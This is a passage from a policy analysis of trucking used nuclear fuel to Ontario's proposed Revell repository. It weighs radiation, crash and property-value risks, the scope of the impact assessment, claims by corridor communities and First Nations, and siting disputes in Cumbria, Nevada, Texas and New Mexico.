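Canadian work since then has been narrower. NWMO published reports in 2023 on collision data and on how the package performs, but it has not published a comparable assessment of the actual routes to Revell. Nishnawbe Aski Nation, which represents First Nations across northern Ontario, commissioned an American consultancy, SC&A, to argue for one. *Proposed Need and Justification for Comprehensive Radiological Health Risk Evaluations* (2026), filed in May, calls the earlier Canadian studies generic and recommends the approach used for Yucca Mountain. Analysts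 would map each route, count the people within 800 metres of it and estimate their total dose. For a severe accident, they would include everyone within 80 kilometres and model how the wind would spread a release.

SC&A gives no risk estimate, so its paper is not evidence that the risk is higher than NWMO thinks. The firm also does this kind of modelling commercially. Still, its request is reasonable. In 2012 Batters and colleagues called a detailed assessment premature because nobody knew where the repository would be, but the location has been known since November 2024. Route data could also be used to answer local questions that an average cannot, such as how long a lorry would wait beside a particular school.

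### Heavy lorries on Highway 17

A loaded lorry would weigh about 57 tonnes. NWMO compares it to a logging truck and expects the shipments to add about 0.5 per cent to traffic on the Trans-Canada Highway, which is Highway 17 near the site. A small increase in traffic should bring a small increase in crashes, so NWMO's conclusion that the shipments should not increase the potential for collisions does not follow. The 0.5 per cent is also measured against all vehicles, so the percentage increase in heavy lorries would be larger.

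Taylor's figures imply that NWMO's lorries would travel about 56 million kilometres with fuel on board, or 111 million including the empty returns (trips from each storage site multiplied by distance). Large lorries in the United States are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. At that rate, NWMO's lorries would be in roughly one fatal crash over the life of the programme. The rate could be several times higher on a two-lane northern road in winter, or lower because NWMO plans to use two drivers, speed limiters and radar that helps drivers avoid collisions. An escort car would follow each lorry, doubling the total distance driven.

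Radiation from the cargo looks far less dangerous to people along the route than being hit by the lorry. Suppose 100,000 people lived 30 metres from the road and each received the full 0.000032 mSv a year for 46 years. Regulators commonly assume that a dose of 1,000 mSv adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. On that basis, the chance of one or more extra deaths in the group would be less than 1 per cent.

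Local crash and closure rates would improve the estimate, but neither NWMO's summary nor SC&A's paper gives any for Highway 17. An earlier crash shows how the two dangers can occur together. On 2 May 2001 two lorries, one carrying radioactive iridium used to inspect metal, collided head-on east of Dryden, killing four people and closing the highway. Paul Filteau, who describes the accident in a comment on the federal registry, *Initial Project description DGR* (2026), puts it on Highway 11, but the Trans-Canada at Dryden is Highway 17.

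The iridium containers held despite the fire. But according to Filteau, the lorry had no radiation signs, its drivers had no training in handling the material, and the nuclear regulator's representative took nearly 13 hours to arrive. A used-fuel shipment would have an escort and a tracking centre, so its crew would be much better prepared, but local firefighters might still reach an accident first. A 2018 study of first responders in northern Ontario, in which Northwatch took part, found that their training for radioactive cargo was minimal and relied mostly on a general guidebook.

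NWMO also points to more than 20,000 used-fuel shipments worldwide without harm from a release in an accident. Canada itself has little experience at this scale. It now moves about five used bundles a year, according to Northwatch, usually one at a time for research. The repository would need 120,000 a year. A small town on the route would therefore have to prepare for an emergency that will probably never happen there, and preparing would cost money even if no accident occurred.

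### When fear lowers the price of a house

Buyers may avoid a house near the route even if the shipments are safe. Gawande and Jenkins-Smith tested this in *Nuclear Waste Transport and Residential Property Values* (2001). In the 1990s, used fuel from foreign research reactors arrived by sea near Charleston, South Carolina, and continued by rail to a government site inland. The shipments were widely publicized. The study compared more than 9,000 house sales in three counties along the line, adjusting for the features of each house and its surroundings.

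In urban Charleston County, a house on the route sold for about 3 per cent less than a similar one five miles away. The study found no clear effect in the two more rural counties, where people may have been more used to the nuclear industry or houses may have had fewer potential buyers anyway. This difference between counties makes it hard to predict the effect in northern Ontario. The effect might also fade once shipments become routine.

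A loss of 3 per cent would still be substantial. On a house worth C$300,000 it would be C$9,000, slightly more than the C$8,300 per resident that Ignace received as a lump sum. Across 10,000 such houses, the loss would total C$90 million, nine times Ignace's lump sum.

A court has ordered compensation for this kind of loss. In *City of Santa Fe v. Komis* (1992), the city had taken part of a family's land for a road that would carry waste to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in southern New Mexico. A jury awarded the owners about US$884,000, including about US$338,000 because public fear of the road had lowered the value of the land they kept. The evidence included an opinion poll. New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld the award, ruling that the owners had to prove a loss in market value but not that the fear was reasonable.

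That rule makes sense for property owners, since a seller loses the same amount whether or not buyers are right about the danger. But the Komis family could claim compensation because the city had taken some of their land. NWMO plans to build only a new turn-off from Highway 17, access roads and perhaps a rail spur, so nearly everyone along the existing highway would get nothing under a similar rule.

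Peace of mind is harder to measure, and SC&A left it out, along with changes in how people use the land. A family that stops picking berries beside the road has lost something even if its house keeps its value. Surveys before and after the first shipments could show how common such losses are, but the results would come too late to help decide whether the shipments should start.

### What the numbers mean for a claim to a say

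Transport exposes many people to very small doses of radiation. The NRC's *Table S4*, an older American estimate, put the number of people along the routes from a single reactor at 600,000, each receiving at most 0.0006 mSv a year. All of them would have a claim under the all-affected principle. If the rule were instead based on measured exposure, a threshold low enough to include them would also include anyone who takes a short flight.

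Radiation risk is therefore a weak reason to give corridor communities a veto. A severe accident would badly harm some of them, but nobody can tell in advance which ones, and such an accident is so unlikely that it adds little to any one town's expected harm. The communities have a stronger case for money and a hearing, because they need trained firefighters and their residents' homes could lose value, while the benefits under the hosting agreements go elsewhere.

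The size of a route community's stake depends mostly on whether fear counts. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not treat strong feelings as a stake, but a C$9,000 loss on a house clearly affects the owner's interests. A city on the route would have almost no weight if a siting body counted only radiation, but it could outweigh the host if the body counted house prices. Counting house prices would also let campaigners on both sides gain influence by making people more or less afraid. A guarantee of property values, like the one Melgund's board requested, would avoid some of these problems.

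Exposure also varies along the route. Shipments from different power stations could use different roads near Toronto, but they would converge on the way north. The direct route along Highway 17 reaches the site from the east through Ignace, so nearly all the lorries would pass through the town that accepted the repository. Dryden is on the far side of the site and might get almost no shipments, so greater danger from them would hardly strengthen its claim to count as affected.

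## What say have communities along transport routes been given?

When Ignace's council accepted the repository, it also accepted the lorries that would carry the waste there. Shipments from southern Ontario would pass through many other communities before reaching Ignace, and NWMO has not made their consent a condition of the project. So far these communities have mainly been able to send comments to the federal government, and much of that effort has gone into arguing about whether the impact assessment should cover the shipments at all.

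### NWMO's case for leaving the highways out

NWMO's project description of December 2025 included a new turn-off from Highway 17, access roads and a possible rail spur, but not the transport of waste from the power stations. In March 2026 NWMO explained that Canadian assessments study the effects of proposed changes, and that it would change nothing else on the country's roads and railways. Carriers already move radioactive material on existing highways, under rules enforced by the nuclear regulator and Transport Canada, the federal transport department.

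This argument has some merit. Every new mine or sawmill puts traffic on distant roads, and an assessment that traced each lorry to its origin would be hard to finish. Reviewing the certified package again would also repeat the regulator's work.

Shipments of used fuel are rare in Canada today. The repository would make them routine for decades, even if the roads themselves did not change. The added radiation risk may be very small, but the increase is still an effect of the project.

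NWMO had also led people to expect more. In a 2021 planning document, it wrote that regulators would consider its transport plan, "or elements of the plan", once it had chosen a site. The Canadian Environmental Law Association's *Comments on the Proponent's Initial Project Description* (2026), written for the campaign group We the Nuclear Free North, treats NWMO's later position as contradicting that promise. The promise was too vague to be contradicted in this way, since a turn-off could count as an element of the plan, but few readers in 2021 would have taken it to mean so little.

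The association has better evidence in a 2016 study by Ontario Power Generation, one of the companies that fund NWMO. The company wanted to bury less-radioactive waste beside the Bruce power station, and compared that site with a distant one in crystalline rock, the type found at Revell. It counted journeys of up to 2,000 kilometres against the distant site because they would produce more greenhouse gases and kill more wildlife, though it did not expect serious harm to air quality. If transport is a reason to prefer a nearby site, the assessment of a distant site should also cover it.

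### Why opponents say the shipments are part of the project

Federal guidance lists five things to consider when deciding whether an activity is "incidental" to a project and so belongs in its assessment:

1. whether the activity is subordinate or complementary to the project;
2. whether the company behind the project controls it;
3. if someone else carries it out, whether the company can direct them;
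4. whether it benefits only that company;
5. which federal or provincial rules already apply to it.

The first four favour including the shipments. Nobody would send the fuel to northwestern Ontario without a repository there, NWMO would take charge of it when it left the power stations, and no other company would use the transport service. The Nuclear Fuel Waste Act also includes transport in its definition of managing the waste.

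NWMO's fifth argument is its best, but Nishnawbe Aski Nation (2026) replied in a February letter to the federal agency that the existing rules deal with different questions. Specialists check the package, the emergency plan and the security plan before a transport licence is issued. They do not study social and economic effects or effects on treaty rights. The regulator does not require an environmental review for these licences because it holds that transporting nuclear substances has "no interaction with the environment". Those deciding on a licence would not have to consider the effect on hunting if hunters began to avoid land near the highway.

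Nishnawbe Aski Nation cites two earlier assessments that included long journeys. One, for the closure of a reactor at Whiteshell in Manitoba, covered moving waste nearly 2,000 kilometres to Chalk River. The other, for a mining project, included places along a haul route of almost 400 kilometres. These cases show that officials can assess shipments on existing roads, but not how closely they must study each town.

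Past court rulings do not clearly favour either side. The Canadian Environmental Law Association accuses NWMO of "project-splitting", or leaving out part of a project to avoid a full review. It relies on a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that officials must assess the whole project as the company proposes it. That ruling gives the association limited support, because NWMO left long-distance waste transport out of the project it proposed. A Newfoundland court offered stronger support in 1997, when it held that a company's own description of a project could not settle what a review should cover.

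The closest case is the Trans Mountain pipeline expansion. In 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal quashed its approval, partly because the energy regulator had left the resulting oil tanker traffic out of the project without proper justification. The regulator had said it would consider shipping under a different law, an argument much like NWMO's. After the ruling, it assessed the tankers and found they would probably do significant harm to endangered killer whales, but Cabinet approved the pipeline again in June 2019. Corridor communities could therefore win the dispute over scope and still get the shipments.

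Nishnawbe Aski Nation also objects to the timing. If officials approve the repository first, communities will later be able to discuss only how the waste travels, and they would have a much smaller stake in that choice.

### What the federal agency decided

In April, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada accepted part of the opponents' argument. In its *Draft Integrated Tailored Impact Statement Guidelines* (2026), it found that transport was incidental to the project and could cause harm within federal jurisdiction. But it said it would leave out the highways, which belonged to the province and the municipalities, because they were outside its mandate. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) would have to assess effects in an area that included, at a minimum, the turn-offs and the rail spur.

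Peter van Wyck, a communications professor at Concordia University in Montreal, pointed out the inconsistency two days later. In *Comment on the Draft Integrated Tailored Impact Statement Guidelines*, van Wyck (2026) argued that the agency can study how the project's lorries would affect people beside a provincial highway without assessing or regulating the highway. This is a good answer to the point about jurisdiction, because Ontario's ownership of the road does not make the shipments provincial, and the agency noted that nuclear projects are federal undertakings whose health, social and economic effects it must consider.

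The final July guidelines went a little further. According to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Summary of the Integrated Guidelines* (2026), NWMO must assess the effects of transport around the site and along Highway 17 between Dryden and Ignace under a range of conditions, including bad weather and travel near water.

| Stage | Where effects of transport are assessed | What the rest of the route gets |
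|---|---|---|
| NWMO's proposal, December 2025 | New turn-off, access roads and possible rail spur | No assessment |
| Draft guidelines, April 2026 | At least the area around the turn-offs and spur | An updated transport plan and an emergency plan, neither tied to a place |
| Final guidelines, July 2026 | Around the site, and Highway 17 between Dryden and Ignace | An updated transport plan that takes comments into account |

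For the rest of the route, NWMO must update its 2021 transport plan. The update must describe the packaging, the criteria for choosing routes, the security and emergency arrangements, and how NWMO would reduce harm. NWMO must consider what Indigenous peoples, government experts and the public tell it while it prepares the assessment. It must also examine possible accidents, such as the failure of a transport package.

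A general plan could improve safety everywhere, but a town could not use it to find out how long an ambulance would take to arrive or where traffic would go if a crash closed the only road. In the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's draft, officials defended this by saying that NWMO was still early in its planning, that shipments would not start until the 2040s, and that the nuclear regulator would handle consultation in later phases.

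NWMO must assess only a short stretch of road. The part from Ignace to the site is about 2 per cent of the journey from the Bruce power station, and the part from the site to Dryden would carry little of the fuel. One registry comment, *Transportation Must Be Included in the Nuclear Impact Assessment*, argues for a full assessment because Highway 17 is Dryden's main street, with shops and pavements along two kilometres of it. The required assessment already includes Dryden but leaves out cities that almost every lorry would pass through.

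The agency justified its choice by calling this a "known" segment of the route, but other segments are just as certain. Highways 11 and 17 take different paths across much of northern Ontario and join at Nipigon, east of Thunder Bay. NWMO might still send some of the fuel by rail, but any lorry carrying it from southern Ontario, Quebec or New Brunswick without leaving Canada would have to cross the Nipigon River bridge there. When the bridge failed in January 2016, it cut the only road link between eastern and western Canada.

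Ontario's transport ministry could require a wider study. It requires a traffic study for the new turn-offs, covering all the highways and intersections that the project's traffic might affect, and it must approve the limits of the study area. But two or three lorries a day are unlikely to count as affecting a junction hundreds of kilometres away, and a traffic study would leave out fear, house prices and treaty rights.

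The assessment may matter less if ministers list the repository as a project of national interest. Opponents had expected public hearings to examine the main road and rail routes through the region, according to the Fort Frances Times' *Full vetting on waste plan urged*. Law reported that the official notice about the listing did not mention transport. Ministers could still attach conditions on the shipments, but people along the route do not know whether ministers intend to.

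### What governments along the route asked for

Most requests from the corridor were for a proper study, and some Indigenous governments also demanded the power to refuse. In January the environmental group Northwatch (2026) wrote to municipalities in northeastern Ontario, warning that the region would get "all risk, no reward" and that under NWMO's proposal the federal review would not assess the effects there.

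The council of Mattice-Val Côté, a small township on Highway 11, discussed the letter and then wrote to the agency. In *Transportation of radioactive ways on northern Ontario highways* (2026), the council cited the many accidents on Highways 11 and 17 and said it "fully expects" the review to assess transport. It did not ask for money or a veto. It still did not get what it wanted, because the assessed stretch of Highway 17 is hundreds of kilometres away.

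Nishnawbe Aski Nation, which represents 49 First Nations with about 45,000 people, has asked for much more. Their treaty lands cover two-thirds of Ontario, and the Nation has passed resolutions against burying the waste since 1995. It wants the fuel to stay above ground, as near as possible to where it was produced, and the assessment to cover the complete transport routes. It also says the government needs the consent of its First Nations before any significant step that may affect their territory.

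The Nation says at least six of its members have reserves along routes that NWMO would inevitably use, among them Constance Lake and Long Lake No. 58 on Highway 11. Lorries could take Highway 17 along Lake Superior instead, so use of the Highway 11 route is not inevitable. This uncertainty makes it hard for a First Nation to give or refuse consent. The exact routes are confidential for security reasons, so NWMO could ask a community to accept shipments without telling it whether any would come.

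The Nation's legal point is stronger. NWMO listed only five potentially affected Indigenous groups in its project description. The government may miss Nations whose members hunt or fish along the highways if it relies on the assessment to meet its duty to consult. That duty would probably be modest for lorries on existing roads, but it would still apply. Corridor municipalities have no comparable constitutional right.

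The Anishinabek Nation, a political organisation of First Nations in Ontario, opposes shipments through its lands, although the site lies outside its territory. In August its leader, Linda Debassige, cited the United Nations declaration's article on hazardous materials, according to YourKenora.ca's *Anishinabek Nation reaffirms opposition to nuclear waste repository*. The declaration's article covers storage and disposal but does not mention transport through Indigenous lands. Nishnawbe Aski Nation argues that it also applies to transport, because disposal at Revell requires it. That reading is possible, but the argument is weaker than Eagle Lake's, and October's appeal ruling in the Kebaowek case weakened both arguments.

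In November 2025 the Chiefs of Ontario, which brings together First Nations leaders from across the province, also opposed transport without the consent of every affected Nation. In their resolution, quoted by the Canadian Environmental Law Association, they requested enough money and technical help for Nations along the routes to take part in every stage of the assessment and licensing. Ministers could grant that request without deciding who has a veto, and it would help those Nations examine NWMO's transport plan before it becomes final.

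Residents of Thunder Bay, the largest city in the northwest, have objected on their own behalf. In *Transportation corridor*, Lavoie complains of lorries passing through the city three times a day for 50 years, on highways that crashes and bad weather had closed several times in the previous month. In *Hwy 17*, a resident of Biigtigong Nishnaabeg, a First Nation on the north shore of Lake Superior, writes that there is only one road in and one road out. Both are worried about closures, which are far more likely than a leak. Even if a damaged lorry released nothing, it could block a community's route to a hospital for hours while specialists travelled to the scene.

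Atikokan learned later than most communities that it might be on a route. On 28 September 2026, NWMO staff told its council that it was "reasonable to think" lorries would come through the area, with the first shipments due in 2043. Mayor Rob Ferguson said it was insulting that NWMO had left the town out of its first studies, according to the Fort Frances Times' *"Reasonable to think" some used nuclear fuel shipments would pass through Atikokan*. NWMO representative Jamie Matear replied that "perhaps we made a mistake" and apologised. One councillor, Stimson, disagreed that NWMO had slighted the town.

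NWMO must already study Atikokan as a nearby town, but that does not require it to assess shipments on Highway 11. The town received an apology and an offer of tours and educational sessions 22 months after NWMO chose the site.

### What western American states obtained

Governments along the routes to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico got much more say, although they have no veto either. The plant takes waste from nuclear weapons work, such as clothing and tools contaminated with plutonium, but not used fuel. Its first shipment arrived in March 1999, after western states had spent about a decade negotiating with the US Department of Energy through the Western Governors' Association.

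State inspectors check each lorry under a stricter procedure than usual, and it cannot leave until they find no defects. Drivers delay departure in bad weather and stop at agreed parking places if it worsens on the way. State officials see the schedule weeks ahead and can follow the lorries by satellite. Federal money helps train police officers, firefighters and hospital staff along the routes.

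Congress wrote some of this into the plant's Land Withdrawal Act of 1992, which requires the department to notify states and tribes of shipments and to support emergency training. The Act also barred shipments from the Los Alamos laboratory until New Mexico had built a bypass around Santa Fe or received enough money to build one. The bypass burdened its new neighbours, including the Komis family, who won compensation when the city took part of their land for it.

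The plant has since received more than 13,000 shipments, and no container has leaked in a road accident. The states' conditions may have done little to prevent leaks, because the containers are very strong and were unlikely to leak anyway. Inspections and weather rules are more likely to have prevented ordinary crashes.

The arrangement also weakens the security argument for keeping governments along the route uninformed, because officials can receive dates and routes in confidence. Nishnawbe Aski Nation could agree to similar terms for its emergency staff, even if NWMO never published a timetable.

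The states succeeded partly because they negotiated together. The department needed their police and emergency services, and would have found a group of governors hard to ignore. A township of a few hundred people on Highway 11 has no such influence alone. Northern Ontario's municipalities and First Nations could form a joint body, but they disagree about the repository. Ontario owns the highway and licenses the drivers, so an agreement would probably need the province's support.

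In 1987, Congress also gave communities on the way to a used-fuel repository a right to training. Section 180(c) of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act requires the Department of Energy to give states and tribes technical help and money to train local safety officials wherever it plans to send used fuel under the Act. The training must cover routine shipments and emergencies. The money comes from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which nuclear power customers paid into through their electricity bills.

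The people who used the electricity pay for the firefighters, which is a sensible way to share the cost. But it is a narrow right that does not compensate homeowners, pay for roads or let a state refuse a shipment. It covers only transport by the department, so a private company sending fuel to a private storage site would not have to provide the money. And since Yucca Mountain never opened, nobody knows how well the law would work during a large shipping programme.

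The Canadian draft guidelines require NWMO to describe how it would train and coordinate with first responders and Indigenous communities. This requirement is weaker than section 180(c) because a description in a plan does not entitle a volunteer fire department to funding.

### Should a community on the route be able to refuse?

People along the route would bear some of the project's burdens while others receive the payments. Ignace had the power to refuse the project and negotiated a C$10 million lump sum, but Mattice-Val Côté had no such power and has no agreement. A veto for communities along the route would give NWMO a reason to bargain with Mattice-Val Côté, as it did with the hosts. It would also let Thunder Bay decide for itself, because Ignace cannot consent on its behalf.

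The main objection is that a route works only if every part of it is open, so any one community could block the project by refusing, and each would know this when it named its price. If the repository were worth C$1 billion more to the owners of the waste than the next best option, each of 25 communities could ask for C$100 million without seeming greedy, but their requests would total C$2.5 billion and the project would fail.

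Other roads reduce the problem, but only where they exist. Suppose that lorries could take either of two highways, each with ten communities, and then had to use a shared stretch with five more. Each community has a veto and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the two highways is open is

1 − (1 − 0.9¹⁰)² = 0.58

and the chance that the shared stretch is open is

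0.9⁵ = 0.59

so the chance of a complete route is 0.58 × 0.59, or about 34 per cent. The five communities on the shared stretch reduce the odds about as much as the other twenty together. In northern Ontario, that power would belong to places around Nipigon and Thunder Bay. Communities on the separate parts of Highways 11 and 17 would often be able only to send the lorries to each other.

In 1976 New York City banned most shipments of used fuel through the city, which closed the road route from Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The laboratory sent its fuel by ferry to Connecticut instead, past people who had not agreed to the shipments either. The federal government later issued rules that overrode such bans, and a federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1983. American states can still choose which main roads the lorries use, after consulting the places affected, but they cannot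 close every route.

Reciprocity is another argument against letting towns refuse cargo they dislike. Towns in northern Ontario depend on lorries that carry petrol, propane and food through other towns, and petrol tankers kill people in crashes far more often than used fuel does. If each town could refuse cargo, all of them would be worse off. This is a good reason not to give towns a general right to close public highways, but it is less convincing for a programme that would send about 32,000 loads to one place over half a century, since the towns on the way would get nothing in return.

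If communities along the route refused the shipments, people elsewhere would also be affected, because the fuel would stay in storage beside Lake Huron and near Toronto, where many more people live. Those people may prefer to keep the fuel there, as Nishnawbe Aski Nation proposes, but communities along Highway 11 cannot make that choice for them.

These objections are strong enough to reject a separate veto for every community on the route, but not to reject payment. Paying these communities as much per person as the host would make little sense, though. At Ignace's rate of about C$8,300 per resident, Thunder Bay's 109,000 people would receive about C$900 million, or 3.5 per cent of the project's cost, for a much smaller burden than the host's.

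A charge for each load would fit the burden better. Illinois has charged carriers US$2,500 for each lorry-load of used fuel and spends the money on inspections, escorts and emergency preparation. A charge of C$2,500 on each of NWMO's 32,000 loads would raise C$80 million, about 0.3 per cent of the cost of the repository. Each community's share would rise with the number of loads passing through it, so a town on a road that NWMO never used would get nothing.

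Corridor communities could also have a collective say over which route NWMO uses and under what conditions. A joint body could require inspections, rules for bad weather and paid training before the first lorry leaves, without giving each member a veto over the project. NWMO would need to agree to this before the government approves the repository, because in the 2040s the tunnels will already be built and the communities will have much less to bargain with.

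## What happens when a willing town and its county or state disagree?

Ignace belongs to no county, so once its council had said yes, no larger local government could overrule it. Larger governments did oppose other willing communities in northwest England in 2013, at Yucca Mountain in 2002, and more recently at two proposed storage sites in Texas and New Mexico. None of the four projects has gone ahead.

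### Cumbria: two boroughs against their county

Cumbria contains the Lake District National Park and Sellafield, a nuclear site in what was then the borough of Copeland. In 2013 Sellafield held over 70 per cent of Britain's higher-activity waste, according to a council report by Smith (2013), *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely*. When the government asked in 2008 for communities that might host a repository, Copeland and the neighbouring borough of Allerdale responded, and the county council joined them.

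On 30 January 2013 the three councils voted on whether to enter the fourth of six stages. That stage would have involved four or five years of desk studies, with no drilling, and the councils could still have pulled out at any time before construction.

Ministers had accepted in November 2011 that both levels of local government had to agree, according to the UK government's *Energy Secretary responds to Cumbria nuclear waste vote*. Copeland Borough Council's *Minutes of the Meeting Held on 14 February 2013* (2013) record that its officials called this the principle of "3 green lights", from the district, the county and central government. The county's veto therefore came from a political promise, as the hosts' veto did in Canada. It also made practical sense, because English county councils run the roads and draw up plans for waste sites, so the project would eventually have needed the county's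 cooperation.

| Who was asked | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland's executive | 6 | 1 |
| Allerdale's executive | 5 | 2 |
| Cumbria County Council's cabinet | 3 | 7 |
| Copeland residents, 2012 poll | 68% | 23% |
| All Cumbria residents, 2012 poll | 53% | 33% |
| Ennerdale parish referendum, on hosting a repository | 5.2% | 94.3% |

Each council left the decision to a small group of leading councillors. Of the 24 who voted, 14 were in favour and 10 were against, but the county's refusal was enough to end the process. Allerdale voted last, after the outcome was settled. Its leader, Alan Smith, said he thought the county had "got it wrong", according to ITV's *Allerdale vote YES to look for nuclear waste site* (2013).

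The county's leader, Eddie Martin, doubted that west Cumbria's rock was suitable and argued that the government should look for the safest place, not the easiest. He also said councillors were worried about their legal right to withdraw, and feared for the Lake District's reputation if the area became known as the country's underground waste store, according to BBC News' *Cumbria nuclear project rejected by councillors*.

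Only the point about reputation depends on the county being larger than the boroughs. Unsuitable rock would have endangered people near the repository most, and the right to withdraw mattered equally to all three councils. They had postponed their votes in October 2012 to press ministers on both. In December a minister promised that proposals to put the right into law would follow within 18 months. The boroughs were willing to rely on that promise, but the county was not. If the right had been secure, the county could have let the desk studies go ahead and withdrawn if the rock looked unsuitable.

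Evidence about how a repository would affect the Lake District's reputation was limited. *The Final Report of the West Cumbria Managing Radioactive Waste Safely Partnership* (2012), from the advisory body that the councils had set up, warned of risks to tourism, farming and food businesses. The tourist board, Cumbria Tourism, stayed neutral because it found the evidence of harm inconclusive, but it would have objected strongly to a repository inside the national park.

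The borough leaders told the energy secretary that they had "a very clear and evidenced mandate" from their residents and that their communities had lived with nuclear waste for over 50 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Cumbrian councils to explore radwaste options*. The mandate came largely from a telephone poll of 3,000 Cumbrians, described in World Nuclear News' *Cumbrians back repository site search*. The poll also found a majority for continuing across the whole county, so it is not obvious that the county cabinet spoke for the wider region. But the pollsters asked only about joining a search, and some people who supported that might have refused an actual site.

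Residents of Ennerdale, a parish inside Copeland, were much less willing. In their own referendum on hosting a repository in or around the parish, turnout was 72.3 per cent and nearly all voted against. The parish had no veto, so Copeland, as the larger government, could overrule its residents.

Opponents also brought a petition against any search within the national park, which by their count had 16,000 signatures. One of them told Copeland's executive that the park was a national asset, according to Copeland Borough Council's *Statements of Executive Decisions* (2013). That argument would also give people far outside Cumbria a claim to a say.

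Edward Davey, the energy secretary, closed the search in west Cumbria the next day in a *Written ministerial statement*. Copeland's leader offered to "go it alone", but the agreement with the county ruled that out. A county scrutiny panel unanimously upheld the refusal in February (Blake, 2013, *Cumbria nuclear store decision upheld on appeal*). The waste stayed at Sellafield, in Copeland, the borough that had voted to look for a permanent site. Britain later restarted its search under different rules about whose agreement counts.

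### Yucca Mountain: a state veto that Congress could override

Yucca Mountain is on federal land in Nye County, Nevada, about 150 kilometres north-west of Las Vegas. Nye County's government largely favoured the repository, which was expected to bring jobs and federal money. As an "affected unit of local government", the county could get funds to study the project but had no vote on it. The state opposed the repository, as did Las Vegas and surrounding Clark County, where most Nevadans live.

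The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 allowed the host state to file a formal objection, called a notice of disapproval. The objection would stand unless both houses of Congress voted to override it. Congress had 90 legislative days to do so and needed only a simple majority (American Institute of Physics [AIP], 2002).

President George W. Bush approved the site in February 2002, after the government had spent 12 years and US$6.8 billion studying it. On 8 April, Governor Kenny Guinn filed Nevada's objection. In the accompanying *Statement of Reasons*, Guinn (2002) appealed to science, law and the respect the federal government owed a state.

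The House of Representatives overrode Nevada's objection on 8 May by 306 votes to 117 (UPI, *House overrides Nevada's Yucca veto*, 2002). The Senate followed on 9 July by 60 to 39 (Physics Today, *Senate Approves Yucca Mountain, but Nevada Continues to Fight*, 2002). Bush signed the resolution, Public Law 107-200, two weeks later.

Congress needed only a simple majority to override Nevada's objection. If the Act had required two-thirds of each house, as for a president's veto, Nevada would have won, because only 60 senators, about 61 per cent of those voting, voted to override. Many members also represented states that wanted to get rid of their own used fuel, so they had a reason to vote against Nevada.

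During the House debate, Nevada Republican Jim Gibbons asked where his colleagues who believed in "states' rights, local control" had gone, according to CBS News. The question was fair for members who defended both principles on other subjects, but Nevada was not offering local control to Nye County either.

The override only allowed the Department of Energy to apply for a licence. Dario Herrera, chairman of Clark County's commission, said, "Today we lost a battle, but we will win the war" (PBS, 2002). Nevada had already filed lawsuits, and in 2004 a federal court threw out part of the radiation standard for the site. The department had planned to apply in December 2004 but did not do so until June 2008.

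By then Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had long fought the project, was Senate majority leader. Barack Obama also opposed it. In 2010 his administration tried to withdraw the licence application, and Congress stopped paying for the work. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, suspended its review the following year. The 2002 law approving the site remained in force, but later politicians did not have to fund the project.

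### Texas and New Mexico: invitations that the states rejected

Private companies proposed to store used fuel on the surface in Texas and New Mexico until the country had a repository. Local governments had invited both projects. The NRC's licences would last 40 years and could be renewed for another 40.

Andrews County, on the Texas side of the state line, already had a disposal site for less radioactive waste. In a resolution passed before the 2016 licence application, the county called itself a "volunteer community". The site's operator employed more than 170 people there and paid the county 5 per cent of its gross receipts, a share the county expected to exceed US$3 million a year. The county had also issued US$75 million in bonds to buy property that it leased to the operator. It therefore had strong financial reasons to help the company grow. At that time, the state's governor also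 wanted Texas to look for a solution.

People along possible routes objected before the host did. In February 2017 the commissioners of Bexar County, which includes San Antonio, voted unanimously against shipments through their county. One cited the county's history of derailments, according to mySA's *Bexar County tries to avoid nuclear waste shipments* (2017).

Andrews County's commissioners then reversed their position, voting unanimously in July 2021 to oppose the licence after a crowded and sometimes emotional hearing, as Weiss (2021) reports in *Potential Host County Votes to Oppose Proposed Interim Storage Site in Texas*. In the new resolution, quoted by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, they asked the NRC to respect the right of both the county's people and the state to approve or reject the site.

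Two months later, the Texas Legislature passed *House Bill 7* (2021), which bans storing or disposing of high-level waste in the state, except at reactor sites. It also stops state officials from issuing certain water and construction permits for a storage site. The bill was partly a response to the county's vote, according to the Odessa American report *Landgraf*, so the county and the state were on the same side by then. The NRC still issued the licence days later, E&E News reported.

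In New Mexico, the local governments kept supporting their project. The cities of Carlsbad and Hobbs and the counties of Eddy and Lea had formed the Eddy-Lea Energy Alliance to attract business. The alliance had bought 1,000 acres of dry land for the site, where the company Holtec planned to store up to 10,000 canisters. In a presentation, the alliance's vice-chair, Heaton (2019), said the land was 35 miles (56 kilometres) from the nearest town and cited letters of support from all four governments.

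New Mexico's governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, argued that temporary storage would become permanent because Congress had failed to find a repository. In 2023 the state passed a law requiring its consent for such a storage site. The NRC licensed Holtec's storage project that May.

### Who counted as a party in *NRC v. Texas*

Texas and a private landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, asked a federal appeals court in New Orleans to cancel the Texas licence. The court did so in 2023 and later also cancelled Holtec's licence. On 18 June 2025 the US Supreme Court reversed the Texas ruling by six votes to three, according to the Texas Tribune's *Supreme Court clears the way for temporary nuclear waste storage* (2025).

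The case depended on who counts as a "party". Under the Hobbs Act, only a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding can ask a court to review the result. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a party is either the company applying for the licence or someone the NRC has allowed to intervene, as Haemer (2025) explains in *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste*.

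Texas had commented on the environmental review but had never asked to intervene, though it could have done so easily. A state only has to appear, show that the facility is in its territory and identify an interest, while a private company has to show that the project would affect it enough to give it standing. Fasken did ask to intervene, but the NRC's licensing board refused, and another federal court rejected Fasken's appeal.

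The result is easier to defend for Texas than for Fasken. Texas neglected a simple step, while Fasken took it but was kept out by the agency whose decision it wanted to challenge. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined in dissent by two other justices, compared this to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". Axios' *Supreme Court nixes Texas' challenge of nuclear waste license* (2025) reports that Gorsuch thought Texas's comments were enough to make it a party, and that the waste plainly put both the state and its neighbour at risk. The majority held that Fasken had effectively waived its complaint about being left out.

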